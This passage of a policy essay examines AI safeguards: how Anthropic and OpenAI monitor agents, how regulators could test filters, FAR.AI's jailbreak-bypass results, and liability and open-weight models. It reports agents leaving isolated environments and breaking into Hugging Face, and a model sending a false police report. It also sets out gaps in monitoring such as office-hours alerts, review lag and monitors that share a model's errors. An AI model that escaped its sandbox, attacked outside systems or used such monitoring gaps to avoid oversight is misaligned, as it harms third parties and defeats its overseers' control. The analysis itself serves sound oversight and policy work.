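A company can also search its records afterwards, as Anthropic did. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which models had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while preparing transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

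Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. If Claude had wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 920 false alarms to check. After the search, on 28 September, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, more than two months earlier, according to The Hacker News, as cited by Diario TI. The company may not have included that transcript in the search, or may have considered the event less serious.

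### How OpenAI changed its monitoring

In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, the company listed the expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring among its responses to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) followed in October with a description of the expanded system, which has four layers:

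- Activation probes screen the model's internal activity.
- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- An investigative agent can read the whole history and run code in isolation to check what happened.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before it decides whether to alert a person.

This order saves computation, as do the cascades that filter users' requests. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. This adds little protection. If the probes missed 20% of incidents, the sample would send one in 20 of those to the reviewer, so 19% of incidents would go unreviewed instead of 20%. The sample is more useful for measuring what the probes miss. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the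 reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

For that traffic, the checks run at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. That could stop an attack that takes days, but an agent can delete an archive in a second. A human reviewer may also accept an agent's code into a company's software before the monitor has scored it. The company can then use the alarm only to help repair the damage.

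OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but nobody outside the company has published a validation of the result, and OpenAI expanded these monitors after studying the same incident. A case from September is better evidence because it was new. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alarm three minutes later (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*).

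People don't always respond that quickly. OpenAI's alerts to human responders work only during office hours, except in its most advanced training runs, and the company has switched them off for internal Codex traffic. An alert sent at 6 p.m. on Friday and first read at 9 a.m. on Monday would go unread for 63 hours, more than twice the 30-hour lead in the replay. At Anthropic, people reviewed about 30 summaries a week, and METR found that human review lagged by days.

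### Why monitoring is only one layer

OpenAI treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection. It writes that if one layer fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff. The company concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models. It now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and it considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access.

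Doubts about the chain of thought are a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone. An agent on a computer with no internet connection can't attack an outside server, whatever appears in its reasoning. But an agent that repairs a customer's software needs access to that software, so its developer can't isolate it in the same way and has to depend more on the model's own behaviour, limits to its permissions and monitors.

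OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use AI models to watch other AI models. Anthropic's monitors are weaker than the models they watch. A monitor may also fail together with the model it watches, because similar models tend to make similar errors. If an agent mistakes a real target for a simulated one and its monitor makes the same mistake, the monitor won't correct it. Network records are valuable because they show which computers the agent contacted, even when both models are wrong about the target.

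In September, OpenAI went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation should ideally become "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that making safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

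A month without alarms from a monitor doesn't prove that the agents behaved well, because the monitor may have missed misconduct. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take long observation to detect. Safeguards that block an action also make it harder to learn what the model would have done without them. Replaying a known incident can help show how quickly monitors respond, but not how many new kinds of misconduct they would catch.

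According to Diario TI, METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report judged the risk to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. The review was limited because the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). If METR's judgment is right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless the monitoring improves too.

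## How can a regulator test a filter, and what else can a law require?

METR judged Anthropic's safeguards based on a report Anthropic wrote. A regulator with legal powers could run its own test, but it would have to choose the test cases, decide which answers count as failures, and keep up with a system that the company can change at any time.

### What a sound test needs

A regulator should test a filter on questions its developer hasn't seen, because the developer can train the filter on any it has. The regulator could publish half of its questions so that companies know what to expect, and keep the other half secret. If a filter blocked 99% of the published half and 80% of the secret half, the 80% would be the better estimate for new requests. The regulator would need a steady supply of new questions, because a company that receives the secret ones through its ordinary service has them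 in its logs.

Regulators need different material to measure a filter's misses and its false positives. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is prohibited and the filter misses 5% of those. That is five misses per million conversations, so someone reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one. Testers therefore have to write prohibited requests themselves. To measure false positives, they need real conversations, because the rate depends heavily on what users ask, as Anthropic's results for advanced chemistry showed. A regulator's staff could label a sample on the company's premises, which would limit how many people read the conversations, and calculate separate rates for groups such as chemists or speakers of less common languages.

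The conversations a tester needs to check may no longer exist when the tester arrives. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while people are using them, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers no retention at all. An auditor who came once a year could check only the most recent month. Longer storage would improve the audit but reduce users' privacy. Keeping a small random sample until the next audit might be a tolerable compromise.

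The public mainly needs to know how often a prohibited answer reaches a user, so the test should cover the whole system, including the model's own refusals, every filter and any fallback model. The regulator should also test the filter separately, on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise a weak filter could look strong because the model refused most of the test requests.

The tester shouldn't depend on the developer for future work. If a developer chooses and pays its own tester, a strict tester may not be hired again. A regulator could assign the testers and charge developers for them.

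Test results also go out of date. A certificate for Fable 5's safeguards at its launch in June 2026 would not have covered the cybersecurity filter used from July or Anthropic's August revision of the biology filter. The regulator could let the company make urgent repairs immediately, require a short standard test within days, and require the full test only for a new model or a retrained classifier.

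### How government institutes test safeguards

The UK's AI Security Institute has published a five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer first states what its safeguards have to prevent, and against whom. For example, a usage policy might tell users not to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The institute would turn this into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. This is far more demanding because a test can show that the safeguards don't meet it. The developer then lists its safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and writes a justification that all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to collect or check the evidence, and sees value in publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary.

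The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* uses an imaginary developer to show how much evidence is enough. Testers estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. A risk model then converts that effort into an estimate of how much real misuse the safeguards deter. After release, the developer keeps measuring, for example through a bounty programme, and strengthens the safeguards or changes the deployment if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

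This gives a regulator a figure much closer to actual harm than a miss rate, but it depends on assumptions about how many people want to build a weapon and how easily they give up, and testing a filter can't supply those. The example also combines results from separate tests of each component, because testing everything together is often impractical. A regulator should check how the developer allowed for failures that the components share.

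The institute's tests depend on access that companies grant voluntarily, which has sometimes been extensive. CyberScoop reports that when the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards between May and August 2025, the company provided prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to its classifiers, and it acknowledges in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the testers found weaknesses. It patched some of them, and after one attack it rethought the design of its safeguards instead of fixing only that fault. A regulator with access only to the public product might have taken much longer to find the same problems.

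CAISI, the American testing body, also studied attacks on AI agents through a public competition. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. No model would have passed a rule that required it to have no known bypass. But the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently more secure. A regulator would therefore learn more from how often attacks succeed, or how much effort they take, than from whether any has succeeded.

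None of these tests has the force of a safety certificate. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* notes that the institute's findings are non-binding and that government institutes around the world use different methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation, which is reasonable, since the same system could pass in London and fail in Washington. Secrecy makes results even harder to compare. For instance, CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's filter is public only in Anthropic's summary.

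### A proposed minimum

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a common minimum standard for the most capable models, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Under this standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that users cannot reliably get usable help through any of a defined set of common bypass techniques, alone or combined. The researchers caution that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use.

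Researchers tested models through the developers' ordinary programming interfaces, so the results cover the model and its filters together. They tried 1,000 random combinations of bypass techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. To save money, they tried each combination on eight questions per field, and continued to 24 and then 72 questions only if it kept working. They counted a combination as a universal bypass if it succeeded on at least 75% of the questions in a field.

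| Model | Universal bypasses among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing companies than for estimating what an attack would cost. The gap between companies is very large, and it matters for public safety because a person can try another model if one refuses.

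The zeros do not rule out a universal bypass. The techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations. If 1,000 random draws produce no universal bypass, the true share of universal bypasses could still be as high as 0.38%, or about 380,000 combinations. The researchers also left out methods that adjust an attack according to the model's responses, although these can be particularly effective against strong safeguards. They tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so the result can't be used to assess the June version that the US government restricted.

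The test probably undercounts bypasses of the weaker models too. An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful, and in a check against 600 human labels it missed 23.6% of successful bypasses while wrongly reporting only 2.3% of failed ones. Suppose a combination really works on 90% of questions. With those error rates, the grader would record

0.90 × 0.764 + 0.10 × 0.023 = 69%

on average, so the combination would usually fall short of the 75% mark. In biology the grader missed 33%, so even a perfect bypass would average only 67%. Some combinations did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3, which suggests that the grader's errors fall unevenly. A regulator that set a numerical pass mark would have to publish the grader's error rates along with it, or it would be partly measuring the grader.

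The standard also covers only misses. A model that refused every question would meet it, so a law would need to limit false positives too, as China's reference methods do. With that addition, FAR.AI's test could serve as a minimum. A regulator could presume that safeguards that fail are inadequate, but draw no conclusion about those that pass. A similar test for images could help European courts decide what "state of the art" means in the ban on intimate images, because it would show what competitors' filters already achieve.

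### Two European precedents

The EU Court of Justice has already considered upload filters, in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (case C-401/19). The case concerned a 2019 copyright rule that makes large sharing platforms liable for users' infringing uploads unless they have made best efforts to prevent them. Poland argued that the rule forced platforms to filter every upload and so violated freedom of expression.

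In April 2022, the court accepted that platforms with very large numbers of uploads need automatic filters to comply, and that filtering restricts expression. It upheld the rule because the legislation contained safeguards. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, rightholders have to supply information about their works, and users can complain and have a person review the decision. The court held that a filter that can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would be incompatible with freedom of expression. It also held that the law can't make platforms block material if they would have to assess for themselves whether it is unlawful.

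Much of this reasoning also applies to a law that in effect forces AI companies to filter. Chatbot users have a right to receive information, and a filter that blocks lawful answers restricts that right. The point about independent assessment is especially relevant to intimate images, because a provider could fairly argue that the law can't require its filter to judge whether the person shown consented.

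Other parts apply less well to chatbots. A copyright filter compares an upload with a registered work, while a chatbot's filter has to assess new text. Blocking an upload silences the person who wanted to publish it, but a user denied a chatbot's answer can usually still write the same thing. A platform can restore a wrongly blocked video, but a successful complaint does little for a user who needed an answer days earlier. The judgment also concerns filtering that the law requires, so it doesn't directly limit a safety margin that a company chooses for its own reasons. The court set no error rate, so the meaning of "adequately" remains open.

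Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries, apart from most small firms, to report at least once a year on their automated content moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report twice a year and to break these indicators down by official EU language. The ban on intimate images has no such requirement.

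However, the Act defines content moderation as action against material that users provide. If someone posts a picture from Grok on X, the rule covers X's system for finding and removing it, but probably not the filter that should have stopped Grok from making it, because Grok's output comes from the company's own model. Legislators could extend the duty to generative AI fairly easily, but they should also improve it. An accuracy figure can hide a high miss rate or a high false positive rate, as it did for Jev-Guard. A useful report would give both rates, the material each was measured on, and an estimated base rate.

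### Audits and the definitions behind them

Companies that report under Article 15 measure their own errors. An outside auditor can check those measurements, but needs a standard to check them against. From 1 January 2027, the 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that state law requires. This could make auditors more trustworthy, but the bill doesn't order any company to have a filter audited, so it would apply to filters only when another state law requires the audit.

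Whether an audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 covers filters depends on what the auditor must establish. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan will look at a filter only if the plan includes one. The auditor might then confirm that the company runs the filter as described, but not report how much it misses. To find that out, the auditor would need a duty to judge whether the safeguards work and enough access to test them.

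The European Commission's AI Office formally has such access. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is still enforcing the rules using definitions that the providers largely set themselves. For example, when OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but OpenAI's document doesn't disclose that it reflects a choice to risk overestimating the model's capabilities rather than underestimating them.

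Testing a filter involves many choices that can affect the result. For example, if Anthropic had set its threshold for a "serious" bypass at three test questions instead of five, the same attacks might have produced a longer list of serious bypasses.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgments. For each point, providers would record what they decided and why, but they wouldn't have to decide in any particular way. That would make companies easier to compare without adding much burden. For filters, though, the Office can go further, because it has the power to run evaluations using its own questions and its own definition of failure. The proposal seems most valuable for matters that a test can't settle, such as how much loss of monitorability a company should accept before releasing a model.

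### Technique, result or reasonable care

A law can require a company to use a filter, achieve a measured result, or take reasonable care. The kind of rule determines what the regulator has to prove and how the company can comply badly.

| Rule | Example | What the regulator has to establish | How a company could comply badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a technique | China's requirement to check user input with keywords and classifiers | Whether the company runs one | It installs a weak classifier |
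| Sets a measured result | China's refusal marks for models | Error rates on an agreed test | It tunes the system to the test |
| Requires reasonable care | New York's "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal users | What a careful company would have done | It documents a careful process around a poor filter |

A law that names a technique can leave its requirements unclear, because the same name covers very different products. Ansari compares how four providers offer output filtering. Amazon sells a layer that customers configure, and Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. OpenAI offers a free classifier that protects an app only if the app's programmer calls it. A law that required "output filtering" would have to specify who switches it on and who may adjust it.

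*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) advises regulators to focus on how people use AI and its effects, and to use technical features as proxies for danger only sparingly, because companies can redesign a product to escape a technical definition without making it safer. The EU, for instance, regulated crops altered by one genetic technique, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may carry comparable or greater risks.

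Wang and colleagues would allow technical rules where all three of these conditions hold:

- A rule that doesn't mention the technology would be impractical.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

One of their candidates would require image generators to have filters against non-consensual intimate images of real people. The harm is well documented, and generators can produce these images immediately, cheaply and at scale, so penalties and removal come late. They concede that existing filters haven't fully succeeded. They also note that a law could require an output filter but judge it by whether it achieves a goal, which combines the first two rows of the table.

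Wang and colleagues also argue that general-purpose models are hard to evaluate because they have no defined task, unlike a system that predicts, say, whether a borrower will repay a loan. A filter has a defined task, sorting requests into allowed and prohibited, and testers can compare its verdicts with the correct labels. This makes a measured result much more practical for a filter than for the model behind it. However, a filter's inputs still make it hard to evaluate, because users can send it anything, including messages designed to mislead it.

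Requiring a measured result therefore suits harms that testers can define narrowly, such as undressing a person in an uploaded photograph. For new or disputed harms, a standard of reasonable care is more realistic, because nobody can yet write the test. Under a law that imposed both, a company that passed the test might still breach its duty of care if it ignored reports of a bypass that the test didn't cover, so it would have less reason to tune the filter to the test alone.

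### Models that run without a filter

All of these rules depend on the provider controlling the filter. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer without the filter. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Even a perfect filter on every commercial service would not stop much of this. Bengio and colleagues also estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. If this continues, a filter on a closed model will mostly delay public access to a dangerous ability rather than prevent it, although even a few months can give defenders time to prepare.

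Ansari's survey rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use, including output filters, rate limits, identity checks and cryptographic signatures on an agent's actions. Fifteen of them rest on technology that major providers already use commercially. Ansari also assesses whether each would work against different opponents, including users and deployers (the organisations that run a model). The table counts how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari rated "adequate".

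| Opponent's resources | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Against a state that runs its own models, Ansari rates 17 mechanisms inadequate, three partly effective, and none adequate. Output filtering is among the 17, and Ansari rates it adequate only against users and deployers with few resources. The ratings against states largely reflect where the mechanisms operate. A government with its own copy of a model and its own computers doesn't have to send its outputs through anyone else's filter, however accurate.

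The ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person independently rated how ready seven of the mechanisms were and gave five of them the same rating. Still, the overall pattern is plausible. The ratings of how well the mechanisms work against users are more useful for domestic law, because most people who misuse a chatbot are not intelligence services. Existing tools do fairly well against ordinary users.

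Ansari also considers people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Retraining can directly undo refusals that the developer trained into the model, but a separate classifier, a rate limit or an account ban on the provider's platform can keep working because retraining doesn't change them. A law could therefore require companies that host open-weight models for others to put their own filters around them. That would cover many small businesses and casual users who don't want to run a large model themselves. Someone with suitable hardware at home could still run the model without those filters, and more people might buy that hardware if hosted services became much more restrictive.

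### Removing the knowledge

For downloaded models, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a filter has less to block. Bengio and colleagues find this promising, and there is some evidence that it works better for complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text. It also seems to last longer than "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Researchers have reversed unlearning by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples.

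Developers who use this method can't be sure that they have found every dangerous document in an enormous collection. A user can still paste a document they removed into the conversation, or an agent may find it on the web. For cybersecurity, the method would make the product worse, because programmers who want to repair security holes need the same knowledge to find them as attackers do.

A regulator could test the removal of a dangerous ability more directly than it can inspect training data. Testers would take the model without any filters, retrain it with a fixed number of examples and a fixed amount of computing time, and measure how much of the ability came back. A developer might have to pass such a test before releasing the weights of a highly capable model, since it couldn't recall them afterwards. The limits on retraining would need to rise regularly as computing became cheaper.

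### Checking the user

Verified access could help in the earlier example, where 1,000 people request the same exploit code and ten of them are criminals. Suppose a check of identity and credentials stops eight of the criminals and also deters 90 of the 990 professionals. The check would exclude 80% of the criminals and about 9% of the professionals, leaving 902 users, two of them criminals.

These figures are invented, and a real check could do much worse. All four providers in Ansari's survey already control access by account, but this does not verify a person's identity and purpose. A state can also supply its agents with convincing credentials. Verification is therefore most useful for a small group with an evident need, like the organisations that received Mythos 5. Requiring everyone to prove their identity before asking a chatbot about medicine would expose a great deal of private information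 and add little safety.

### Making someone pay

A law can make companies liable for the harm they cause without requiring the regulator to measure a filter in advance. Liability gives a company a reason to improve its safeguards in ways that no inspector thought to require. The EU's new Product Liability Directive moves in this direction by treating software as a product. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

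Negligence claims are harder to win. Wang and colleagues note that courts usually require harm to be foreseeable, and that the law has generally not held the makers of general-purpose tools liable for misuse. People don't usually sue a telephone company because criminals planned a robbery by phone. A filter can weaken this defence, because a provider that has logged repeated attacks or received a report of a bypass will struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the next one. This gives providers a reason to monitor less, so a law that relies on liability should also require them to keep records and accept reports.

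When a modified model causes harm, a court may struggle to separate the original developer's contribution from that of the person who retrained it. The EU AI Act partly deals with this by treating someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider, but that person may be anonymous or have no money. No AI company could pay for more than a fraction of the damage from a catastrophe such as a pandemic, so liability alone would give companies too little reason to prevent one.

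### Barriers outside the AI system

Wang and colleagues recommend looking at every step between a harmful idea and the harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. A law can require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, and require laboratories that handle dangerous organisms to hold a licence. These rules work regardless of which model the person consulted and whether it had a filter. They could become less effective if AI discovers routes that use uncontrolled materials, so regulators would have to keep checking that the physical controls still work.

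For cyberattacks, the corresponding measure is to repair vulnerable software before attackers reach it, and AI models can speed up the repairs. Intimate images have no comparable barrier because making them takes only a photograph and an image generator, so a filter on the generator matters more here than it does for weapons.
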